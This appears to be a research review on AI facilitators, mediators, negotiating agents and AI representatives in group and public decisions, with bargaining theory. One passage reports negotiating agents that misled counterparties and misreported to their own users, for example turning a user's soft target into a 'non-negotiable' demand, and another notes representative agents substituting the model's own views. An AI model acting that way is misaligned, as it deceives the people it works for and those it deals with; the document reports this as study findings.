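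Tuning a facilitator to users' preferences might also produce one that talks too much. In the comparison of models, participants liked the facilitator built on Claude 4.5 Haiku least. It spoke about twice per round, and the people in its groups sent more messages than those in other groups. Participants preferred the one built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it wrote over four times as many words as the three people combined.

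### Does the group get the right answer?

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested facilitators on a hidden-profile task with 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With one point for each favourable fact and minus one for each unfavourable fact, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But every member received a selection of the facts that made Myloria look best.

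Some groups had no help, and some saw a single reminder to share what they knew. In others, either an extra participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as facilitator, and neither had any information about the cities. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds.

The AI facilitator was good at getting people to contribute. It addressed a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for the human facilitators. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of its groups, compared with 39 percent of the groups without help. Its groups also mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than the groups without help (d = 0.61), whereas the human facilitators made no significant difference.

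The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Eldoron was chosen by 23 percent of groups with the AI, compared with 31 percent of groups without help, 30 percent with a human facilitator and 21 percent with the reminder. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the AI made decisions worse. Participants' ratings of their workload, influence and group's productivity were similar across conditions. They rated the AI above the human facilitators for encouraging people to share information, but found it more distracting, and one complained of being "singled out".

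Córdova and colleagues got a better result with a facilitator that chose when to speak. After each new message, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or play devil's advocate against the emerging favourite. It posted only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. It had no access to the candidates' ratings beyond what people mentioned in the chat. In some groups it posted to everyone, and in others it sent each member private messages.

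Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33 percent) unanimously chose the right candidate. With a public AI facilitator, 26 of 46 (57 percent) did, and the result was the same with a private one. Participants preferred the public facilitator on nearly every question.

This is good evidence that an AI can improve a group's result without supplying the answer. But some of the gain may have come from greater agreement alone, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate.

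Córdova and colleagues used the transcripts to work out how many members of each group had seen enough by the end to identify A as the best candidate. When all three had, 60 percent of groups without a facilitator chose A, compared with 74 percent of groups with one. When at most one member had, the figures were 21 and 45 percent. Perhaps the AI's presence helped well-informed members persuade the others. But three people who agreed on a candidate at random would be right a third of the time, so pushing groups to agree could also produce some of this pattern. Comparing how many individual members voted for A in each condition would help to separate the two explanations.

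Several differences between the two hidden-profile experiments could explain their results. In the hiring task, one member started out favouring the right candidate and could argue for that choice, while in the city task everyone started with the same wrong favourite. The hiring groups were also smaller, had a newer model and a devil's advocate, and knew exactly what made a candidate the right one. Neither experiment compared the AI with a professional facilitator, and no participant had a motive to hide information, as an AI company's delegate might when meeting a rival.

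An AI can also bring in facts that no member has. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in groups of four or five baseball fans who were predicting the results of 34 games. The agent followed the conversation, searched the web for information that seemed to be missing, and posted what it found. Groups picked the winner 76 percent of the time with the agent and 60 percent without it. They got no better at predicting whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line, and were right less than half the time with or without the agent.

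Schumann and colleagues suggest that the agent helps only when people already know something about the task. This is still a hypothesis, because the difference between the agent's effects on the two kinds of prediction narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the team works for Unanimous AI, the company that makes the agent. No other groups received the same facts in an ordinary briefing, so we also can't tell how much of any benefit came from the agent and how much from the facts. Of the participants who answered the survey, 77 percent thought their groups had made their smartest forecasts with the agent.

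### After the discussion

Alsobay and colleagues also calculated what each group would have chosen if it had added up the favourable and unfavourable facts its members mentioned. By this method, 63 percent of the AI-facilitated groups and 60 percent of the groups without help would have picked Eldoron, the right answer. Only 23 percent of the AI-facilitated groups actually did, so at least 40 percent of them had the facts they needed and still chose another city.

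Across all groups, the final choice depended more on what members had heard about Myloria, their original favourite, than on what they had heard about the other cities. This suggests that early impressions influenced how people used new information. If so, encouraging people to share even more facts may not help much.

A facilitator could instead help the group use what it has heard. It might list the facts, ask each member to score every option privately, and reveal the scores before a vote. Alsobay and colleagues propose steps like these, including versions of the Delphi method, in which people judge separately, see a summary of everyone's judgments, and then revise their own. They did not test these steps, so the 63 percent is only what a perfect count could have achieved. They had already told GPT-4o to "act as a scoreboard" for pros and cons, and that was not enough. A simple count also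 works only if people agree on which facts are good and how much each one matters.

### Helping people to disagree

A devil's advocate is meant to stop a group from settling too early. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) put a GPT-5 agent into some groups of three as an ordinary member, and didn't tell the two humans it was an AI until after the experiment. The groups discussed how to rank twelve items by their importance for surviving a plane crash in a frozen wilderness. Each person then made their own ranking, which the researchers compared with an expert's. People improved more if more of their reasoning in the discussion was sound, but talking more did not predict improvement. An AI that supported its teammates encouraged them to combine ideas and build consensus, while one that challenged them provoked more criticism and argument.

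These agents contributed their own ideas to the argument, so they were not strictly facilitators. The exercise dates from the 1980s, and GPT-5 may have learned about it in training. However, both agents had the same information about the task, so such knowledge would not explain the differences between their groups' discussions.

It is harder to disagree with people who control your pay. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, simulated this in 24 groups of four Korean participants. Three played senior employees and one played a junior, who believed the seniors would decide on a bonus. Briefings led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one. Each group made one decision without AI and another with it.

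In half the groups, the AI regularly posted its own counterarguments. In the others, the junior could also send private messages to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Lee and colleagues expected this to make juniors feel safer, because the seniors did not know about the private messages.

The private channel had the opposite effect. Juniors' psychological safety, or how safe they felt speaking up, averaged 4.25 on a seven-point scale without AI and 3.17 when it relayed their messages. Their rating of the overall experience fell from 3.79 to 2.92. When the AI only posted its own counterarguments, the experience rating rose to 4.92 and psychological safety hardly changed.

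This may be because hiding where an objection came from, while protecting the junior's identity, also made the objection easier to ignore. In interviews, juniors said they saw the group dismiss their ideas once the AI had presented them, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Only twelve juniors tried each version, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

Across all conditions, final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. Participants in an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), had a similar experience. One junior felt less alone because the AI had also disagreed, while another saw no reason to make the extra effort if the outcome stayed the same. Lee and colleagues' tasks had no right answer, so we can't tell from them whether groups should have listened to their juniors more. If a junior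 engineer on a safety team had found a real fault, whether the team listened would matter more than how the engineer felt about the meeting.

### What to measure in practice

Most real decisions have no answer key. An organisation can still test a facilitator on past cases whose outcomes it knows but the participants don't, or ask groups for forecasts that it can score later. It should randomly assign some groups to work without the AI, and record each member's choice privately before and after the discussion. The following checks can show whether a facilitator is only making people feel better:

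| What to check | How to check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Score decisions on past cases or forecasts | People say they decided better, but their scores match those of unaided groups |
| Sharing | List in advance what each member alone knows, then search the transcript for it | The AI's summaries mostly repeat what everyone knew already |
| Use of facts | Ask members which facts changed their minds | The group keeps its first favourite despite strong new evidence against it |
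| Participation | Count who speaks and whose suggestions the group adopts | People feel included, but the same members dominate |
| Dissent | Ask members privately whether they still object | Votes become unanimous while private doubts remain |
| Direction | Compare choices with those of unaided groups | Choices shift towards options that the AI repeats |

Simulated groups are a poor substitute for these trials. The AI groups that Shao tested agreed far more often than the human groups they simulated, and discussion improved their accuracy somewhat more often. A developer who tested a facilitator only on AI groups might credit the facilitator with a consensus that the groups would have reached without it.

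Small trials with people can mislead too. Córdova and colleagues had 46 groups in each condition, but could only estimate that having either facilitator multiplied the odds of a correct unanimous decision by between 1.15 and 6.28. A company that tries a facilitator in ten board meetings will learn whether the directors like it, but would need to pool results with other organisations to learn whether it improves decisions.

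## Mediating disputes and bargaining on someone's behalf

The groups in the hiring experiment all wanted to find the best candidate. A buyer and a seller, however, want different prices, and each has a reason to hide the worst price they would accept. They could use an AI mediator, or each could have an AI agent negotiate for them.

### Where a deal is possible

A party's reservation value is the worst price it would accept rather than walk away. If a seller needs at least $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100, any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal. Negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. The total gain is $40 at every price in the zone, and the price only determines how the two people split it. If the seller needs at least $110, the zone doesn't exist, and the right outcome is no deal.

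When a dispute involves several issues, mediation can also increase the combined value of the settlement to both sides. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) uses a role-play about a basketball jersey bought online. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong jersey, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Each side divides 100 points among the things it wants. The buyer gave 57 points to a refund and 14 to keeping its review online, while the average seller gave 39 to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting that review removed.

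Suppose the buyer and seller settle on a half refund and the buyer's review stays up. On these two issues, the buyer gets 42.5 points and the seller 19.5. If the seller instead gives a full refund and the buyer deletes the review, the buyer gets 57 and the seller 30, so both do better. This kind of trade across issues, called logrolling, creates value instead of only dividing it, as haggling over the refund alone would.

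### A mediator between the two sides

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people online to play the seller. OpenAI's GPT-4o always played the buyer, partly because human buyers in earlier versions of the role-play often showed no anger, which left a mediator little to do. Some sellers had no mediator, some had another online worker as mediator, and some had an AI. After each message, a small model rated from one to ten whether the AI mediator should step in, and GPT-5 wrote a message if the score was above seven. Human and AI mediators had the same instructions, and both could see how each side had divided its points.

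| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 53% |
| None | 59 | 46% |
| Online worker | 50 | 42% |

Differences of this size could easily arise by chance, so the experiment does not show that an AI mediator makes agreement more likely.

The evidence on joint value is suggestive at best. Hale and Gratch added up the points both sides scored, counting a walk-away as zero, and measured how much room each dispute left for logrolling:

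integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

Here *b* and *s* list the points the buyer and seller gave each issue. The result is 0 if they spread their points in the same proportions, and it rises as their priorities diverge. When it was high, pairs with an AI mediator tended to score more in total than pairs with a human one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Because walk-aways counted as zero, a higher total could reflect more deals rather than better ones. The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that the AI created more value than having no mediator.

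The evidence on emotion is stronger. Another model scored the emotions in the sellers' messages from 0 to 1. Negative emotion averaged 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke and 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly after human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have spoken. People also rated a sample of the messages. Their scores for anger agreed moderately well with the model's, but their scores for fear and sadness hardly agreed with it.

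The AI also made more concrete suggestions. It proposed a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. In one message, it suggested either a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it. Both sides would update their reviews in either case. In a typical human message, the mediator said that both sides would have to compromise.

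The mediators were novices, and a seller could win at most $3. Because the buyer was an AI, we also don't know how two angry people would have responded. Harvard's Program on Negotiation reports in *AI Mediation* that interest is growing but that mediation by AI is not the norm.

One obstacle to using AI in mediation is confidentiality. Mediators often speak to each side separately, and Kim warns in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* that an unvetted AI tool could expose these conversations. Another obstacle is that many clients now consult their own AI. In *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers told Law360 that this gives clients unrealistic expectations of their claims and makes cases harder to settle. If a chatbot persuades a claimant that a $50,000 case is worth $90,000, the least the claimant will accept rises and may exceed the most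 the defendant will pay. The lawyers' accounts are not a controlled comparison, but they show how advice to one side can make agreement less likely, even while a neutral mediator might make it more likely.

### Agents on both sides

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic's account of the experiment, describes a market with 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging system without consulting anyone.

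The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets with the same people and goods but did not carry out the deals. In the real market and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not learn of this difference until the end.

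In the two mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Across all four markets, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

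The estimates imply that the price would hardly change if both sides moved from Haiku to Opus, because the two price effects nearly cancel. Most of the price advantage is therefore a transfer from whoever has the weaker agent, which gives that person a reason to want a stronger one. The extra deals might have created value, but Anthropic did not measure the total gain from trade.

People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. They also ranked their results from the four markets before learning which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. With so few people, the statistical test could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. But participants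 could compare their results side by side, while a customer in an ordinary market sees only one outcome and so has even less chance of spotting a bad agent.

The bargaining style people asked their agents to use made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and one had told Claude it was "important to be thought of as nice". Anthropic notes that companies might use agents under much harsher incentives.

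An agent weaker than the other side's can still be better than none. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary people help, such as that of lawyers and brokers, that mainly the wealthy can afford now. Someone who would never have challenged an unfair charge could gain from a mediocre agent, even if the company's agent is stronger. Project Deal had no group of people who bargained for themselves, so it can't show how often a weaker agent is better than none.

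### Stronger and weaker agents in simulated markets

Researchers can run thousands of simulated negotiations and know each side's reservation value exactly. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. They told the seller's agent not to sell below an estimated wholesale cost and the buyer's agent not to exceed a budget.

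Weaker models that sold to a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, took in about 9.5 percent less than DeepSeek-R1 did when it sold to itself. Their profits must have been lower by a larger percentage, because the goods cost the sellers the same amount. Weak buyers paid about 2 percent more than a strong buyer did.

In some trials, Zhu and colleagues set the buyer's budget 20 percent below the wholesale cost, so no price could suit both sides. Sellers built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, still accepted a loss in almost 18.5 percent of these cases. Other agents kept haggling until they reached the 30-round limit, although the seller had already stated a final price. Some buyers with generous budgets revealed them when asked and then paid more than the retail price. How often an agent reaches a deal is therefore a poor measure of its skill.

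Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In these negotiations, a supplier makes a product for $30 a unit and a retailer sells it for $60. The retailer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, while the supplier considers the two equally likely. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The quantity determines the total profit, because ordering too much wastes stock and ordering too little loses sales, and the payment divides that profit between them.

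In the main tests, each company's flagship model negotiated with a copy of itself. These pairs achieved 98.9 percent of the maximum joint profit, compared with 91 percent for the weakest tier. In 19.2 percent of their negotiations, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, which the flagships never did.

The flagships lost their advantage when Liang and Xu reduced the value of a deal for each round it took. The flagships kept 65.3 percent of the maximum, and the weakest models kept 65.4 percent. The flagships took 3.25 rounds on average, whereas perfectly rational players would need 1.25. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, so this result is better read as a stress test than as a forecast of real losses.

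Liang and Xu also found that the stronger model does not always get the larger share of the profit. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the retailer's share averaged 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's flagship, though capable, kept only 27 percent when it sold to the other companies' flagships. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so its result may not hold in a market with models from many companies. Liang and Xu did not test Claude.

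The information the agents received about each side's patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how they split the profit. A company might therefore gain by telling its agent to act as though the company lost nothing by waiting. But both agents in the experiment knew each other's true settings, whereas a real opponent would have to decide whether the patience was a bluff.

### Finding trades that help both sides

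Agents would spend less effort dividing value if they were better at creating it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this in negotiations over several issues, telling some agents what the other side wanted. These agents understood this early and often responded to it in their offers, but did not consistently ask for something valuable in return. Their final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring an agent to state what it wanted in exchange for each concession made its individual moves look more strategic, but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

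Reaching a deal quickly can also be a bad sign. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of bargaining agents, found that agents that made an opening offer and then conceded quickly closed deals fast but captured little of the surplus. In one set of negotiations, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro took about two rounds, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four and did better.

Involving the user might help, since the user knows which issues matter. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only a written description of their user's wishes with agents that could consult a user played by another AI model. The user could advise the agent at the start, answer its questions, and approve or refuse the final deal. The study ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models.

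Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average. They made smaller concessions and, in some games, more extreme opening offers. The largest gains came in games about a single price or sum of money, where a better deal for one side is usually a worse one for the other. Agents with a user did not earn significantly more in the two games that involved dividing several kinds of goods, which left more room for trades that benefit both sides. The user seems to have helped the agent get a larger share of the existing value more than create new value.

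Agents with users also behaved worse. The share that misled or improperly pressured the other side, or proposed terms outside the negotiation, rose from 2.6 to 5.5 percent. In 14.3 percent of negotiations, the agent mistreated its own user, most often by misreporting what the other side had said. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

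Pan and colleagues found almost no correlation between an agent's misconduct and its earnings, so a company that checked only the price its agent obtained would not detect the misconduct. Demanding users were not the only cause. When the user replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared, but the agent still mistreated its user in 8.6 percent of negotiations. When the user participated fully, the rate ranged from 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Human users might react differently from simulated ones, for example by asking to see the transcript.

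Inflated demands may be the most serious of these faults for a government or company that sends an agent to negotiate. If both agents present preferences as fixed limits, they can wrongly conclude that no deal would be acceptable to both sides.

### The limit on every mediator

The mediators in Hale and Gratch's experiment could see what both sides wanted. A real mediator has to ask, and the parties may gain by giving false answers. A seller who would take $60 might claim to need $90 to get a higher price. If the buyer also understates what they would pay, the mediator may wrongly conclude that no deal is possible.

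Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can fully solve this problem. They considered a buyer and a seller of a single object, each of whom knows their own value for it but not the other's. An ideal procedure would meet four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
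- **Honesty:** Each party does best on average by reporting its true value, if the other party is honest too.
- **Voluntary participation:** Each party, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as it would by staying out.
- **No subsidy:** The seller receives what the buyer pays, and nobody else adds money.

Under the theorem, no procedure meets all four if the two values are independent and could fall anywhere within overlapping ranges. This also applies to procedures in which people bluff, because a mediator could take honest reports in confidence, work out how each party would have bluffed, and impose the outcome those bluffs would have produced. Any result that haggling can reach in equilibrium is therefore also available to a procedure with honest reports.

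The standard example shows how much is lost. Let the seller's value *c* and the buyer's value *v* each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time the buyer values the object more, and trade would create a gain of *g* = *v* − *c*. Small gaps are more common than large ones, with a probability density of 1 − *g*, so the average gain available, counting the cases with no gain as zero, is:

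∫ g(1 − g) dg, from 0 to 1 = 1/6

A mediator with enough money could secure all the gains from trade. Suppose that whenever *v* is above *c*, the buyer pays *c* and the seller receives *v*. Each party's price then depends only on the other's report, so neither can get a better price by lying. But the mediator pays out *v* and collects only *c*, so it loses 1/6 on average, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that every efficient procedure needs at least this large a subsidy.

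Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. In this example, the conditions of honesty and voluntary participation require an average gap of at least 1/2 between the two values in completed trades. If the parties traded whenever there was a gain, the average gap would be only 1/3. Suppose they trade only when the gap is at least *t*. The average gap then becomes *t* + (1 − *t*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *t* = 1/4. The best possible rule is therefore to trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and the average gain is:

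∫ g(1 − g) dg, from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

This is 27/32, or about 84 percent, of the possible 1/6. Trade now happens 28 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, so nearly half the worthwhile deals fail. The loss of value is smaller because the failed deals are the ones with the least to gain.

In a simple bargaining game, a buyer and seller can miss a trade that would benefit both. Each names a price in secret, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the object is worth *c* to the seller and *v* to the buyer. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If *c* is 0.4 and *v* is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48. They miss a combined gain of 0.2 because each held out for a slightly better price.

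An even simpler method does almost as well. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) examines a mediator who announces a price that both sides can take or leave. Neither side has a reason to lie, because nothing they say can change the price.

| Rule | When they trade | Average gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values known | *v* is above *c* | 1/6 | 100% |
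| Best rule without a subsidy | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c* is below 1/2 and *v* above it | 1/8 | 75% |

Kang and Vondrák also prove that if both values come from the same distribution, a price set at the distribution's average always captures at least half the possible gain. In the standard example, a perfect mediator could add only about nine percentage points to what a well-chosen fixed price achieves.

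### When the limit does not apply

The 84 percent ceiling applies only to this example. The theorem also rests on assumptions that some negotiations don't meet. Both parties must be risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain, and there must be real doubt about whether a deal is worthwhile. If everyone knows that the seller's value is below $50 and the buyer's is above it, they can trade at $50. Liang and Xu's agents were in a similar position, since a product that costs $30 and sells for $60 always leaves a profit to share, so their near-perfect results don't contradict the theorem.

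The possible values must also form a continuous range. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite where they don't, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* recounts that economists have also shown that the lost gains shrink towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but this is little help in talks between two governments.

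AI agents might not play the equilibrium strategies that the original proof assumes. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) extends the impossibility result to a wider class of assumptions about how the parties behave, so irrational expectations are not enough to avoid it. Two agents that always told the truth, even at their principals' expense, would avoid the result and could find every worthwhile deal, but each principal would then have a reason to replace its agent with one that bluffed.

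### What a confidential AI mediator can change

Confidentiality alone does not remove the limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite already assume a trustworthy broker who receives each report in private and follows the agreed rules. The parties still lie to this broker because their reports affect the price. They would have the same reason to lie to an AI that nobody could hack or bribe.

Secrecy can still help real negotiators get closer to the limit. People often withhold information because the other side could use it later or it could leak to the press. In repeated dealings, the mediator may also do better by telling the parties as little as possible. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) examines one such design, in which each side learns about the other's report only from whether a trade takes place. An AI mediator would need to be secure for this to work,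 and Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today.

An AI could make a larger difference by checking claims than by keeping them secret. If it can read a supplier's accounts, the supplier can no longer invent its costs, and the theorem's assumption of private values no longer fully holds. But some values are not documented. If one AI company offered to pay another to delay a product, the second company's accounts might show the revenue it would lose, but not how much its directors care about being first. Both companies could also withhold documents that weakened their position.

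A mediator can also add issues to the negotiation. Two companies might find no acceptable price for a delay, but reach a deal that also covers security research and access to computing power. If the combined package is clearly worth more to both than no deal, they no longer need to decide whether to agree and can look for a simple division that both will accept, though they may still argue over their shares. Logrolling matters most in negotiations over several issues, where the agents that Cosentino and colleagues tested did poorly.

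Economists had already designed efficient procedures that need no subsidy, but some participants who know their own values would expect to lose by taking part. Parties could avoid this by agreeing to such a procedure before they know what any particular deal will be worth to them. For example, two companies might accept rules for sharing the cost of future delays while neither knows which will be ahead. The company that turns out to have more to lose would then want to leave, so the arrangement replaces a private information problem with a commitment problem.

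## Scaling up to public decisions and getting results adopted

The experiments so far involved two bargainers or a handful of people in a chat, but a public decision can affect millions, most of whom will never take part in the discussion. In the early 2000s, the United States began to revise its rules for allocating donated kidneys. It consulted patients, doctors and others over many rounds, which produced a formula that weighs ten variables. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that doctors and patient groups widely praised the formula, but the process took 20 years.

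### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic processes have trouble combining participation (as many people as possible take part), equality (each person's voice counts the same) and deliberation (people think an issue through before they decide). An election has participation and equality, but voters don't have to discuss anything. An open online forum has participation and discussion, but people with spare time or an organisation behind them can dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives a random sample equal time to deliberate, but leaves out everyone else.

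Language models remove one practical limit on scale, the time it takes to read every contribution. If 10,000 people write 100 words each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read it all, while an AI can do it in minutes. But the participants can't read it all, and as *Habermolt* points out, they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention becomes the bottleneck. A system for very large groups can require less of each person, as Polis and Community Notes do, or have an AI take part in the person's place.

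### Short statements and bridging algorithms

Polis is an open-source platform for public consultations. Anyone can submit a short statement, such as "Uber drivers should carry passenger insurance", and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, so arguments can't take over the discussion. The software places people who voted alike near one another on a map and divides the map into opinion groups.

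Polis then looks for statements that every group tends to support. For each group, it adds one to the number who agreed and two to the number who voted, and divides the first total by the second. It then multiplies the groups' results together, so a statement that one group rejects gets a low score even if it is popular overall.

Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea to fact-checking. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes' helpfulness. A plain average would favour whichever political camp had more raters. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree. It fits this equation to the ratings:

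predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the average rating, and *i_u* reflects how generous the rater is. The terms *f_u* and *f_n* place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. The term *i_n* is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and X shows the note if *i_n* is high enough. The fitting process penalises large values of *i_n* more heavily than large values of *f_n*, so the algorithm attributes approval to a shared viewpoint when it can.

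Suppose 80 of 100 people belong to one camp and 20 to the other. The table applies both methods to two invented statements. It assumes that the camps are at +1 and −1 on the viewpoint scale, the first two terms of the equation are zero, and there are no penalties.

| | Large camp | Small camp | Overall support | Polis score | *i_n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement P | 100% | 10% | 82% | 0.13 | 0.55 |
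| Statement Q | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.47 | 0.70 |

P would win a simple vote, but Q wins under both bridging methods.

Both systems keep participation high by leaving out most of the deliberation. Tessler and colleagues note that platforms like Polis are much better at processing votes than the reasons behind them. On X's Community Notes, an accurate note may never appear because one camp refuses to rate it helpful. In July 2025, X began to let AI programs write notes but left the rating to people, so the number of notes can now grow much faster than the attention available to rate them.

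### Sending an AI representative

Habermolt, the public website that gives each user an AI representative, had 159 representatives by May 2026. They had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

The agent first interviews its user and writes a free-text "memory" of their views. The user chooses how often the agent looks for new deliberations, and it joins those it judges its memory sufficient for. It contributes an opinion and its rankings, and the user need not know that the deliberation exists. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews them about the topic before taking part.

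When someone adds a new statement, the system places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking and recalculates the winner. The statement stays there until the agent updates its ranking. The group therefore always has a current result, even if no two members were ever present at the same time.

Habermolt's developers measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, but did not directly test whether the agents represented their users faithfully. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. These results suggest that the agents filled gaps with the language model's own views, though only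 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

Users could have corrected such mistakes, but only 8 of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted opinions ever revised an opinion. The site emailed users each week about an action that might have misrepresented them. Those who revised nothing may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's memory affects only its future contributions, so a user whose agent has repeated a mistake in 30 deliberations has to fix each one by hand.

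The winning statements were also rather vague. Two AI judges usually rated them as more representative of the agents' opinions than a single model's statement, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. When the developers told a single model to be specific, its statements scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about how well these specific statements represented the agents' opinions. One preferred them to the ordinary single-model statements in 26 percent of comparisons, and the other in 87 percent.

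### What people lose by delegating

Someone who delegates a discussion to AI may only read the result, and so miss the chance to learn something and change their mind. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with 746 people in the US. Each person helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion, by sending an AI agent to one, and by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

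Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single AI. They considered being represented about as fair as taking part. Their preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent took part for them, so delegating reduced the shift only slightly. But the other four members of the "direct" discussion were also AI agents, so the experiment can't show what people lose when they no longer meet one another. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly.

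Even if everyone has an agent, some people will have more influence than others. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, agents moved the final budget closer to their users' wishes if those users had told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Speaking later also helped. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those built on Mistral Large the least. Some of these advantages would be easy to remove, for example by limiting message length, but the advantage of a better model is harder to remove if richer participants can buy one.

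Anthis and colleagues first asked the agents to write rules for swarms of AI agents. In 1,000 trials, the agents always agreed at the first opportunity, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. Acceptance of a text by a thousand AI representatives may therefore be weak evidence that their users would accept its trade-offs.

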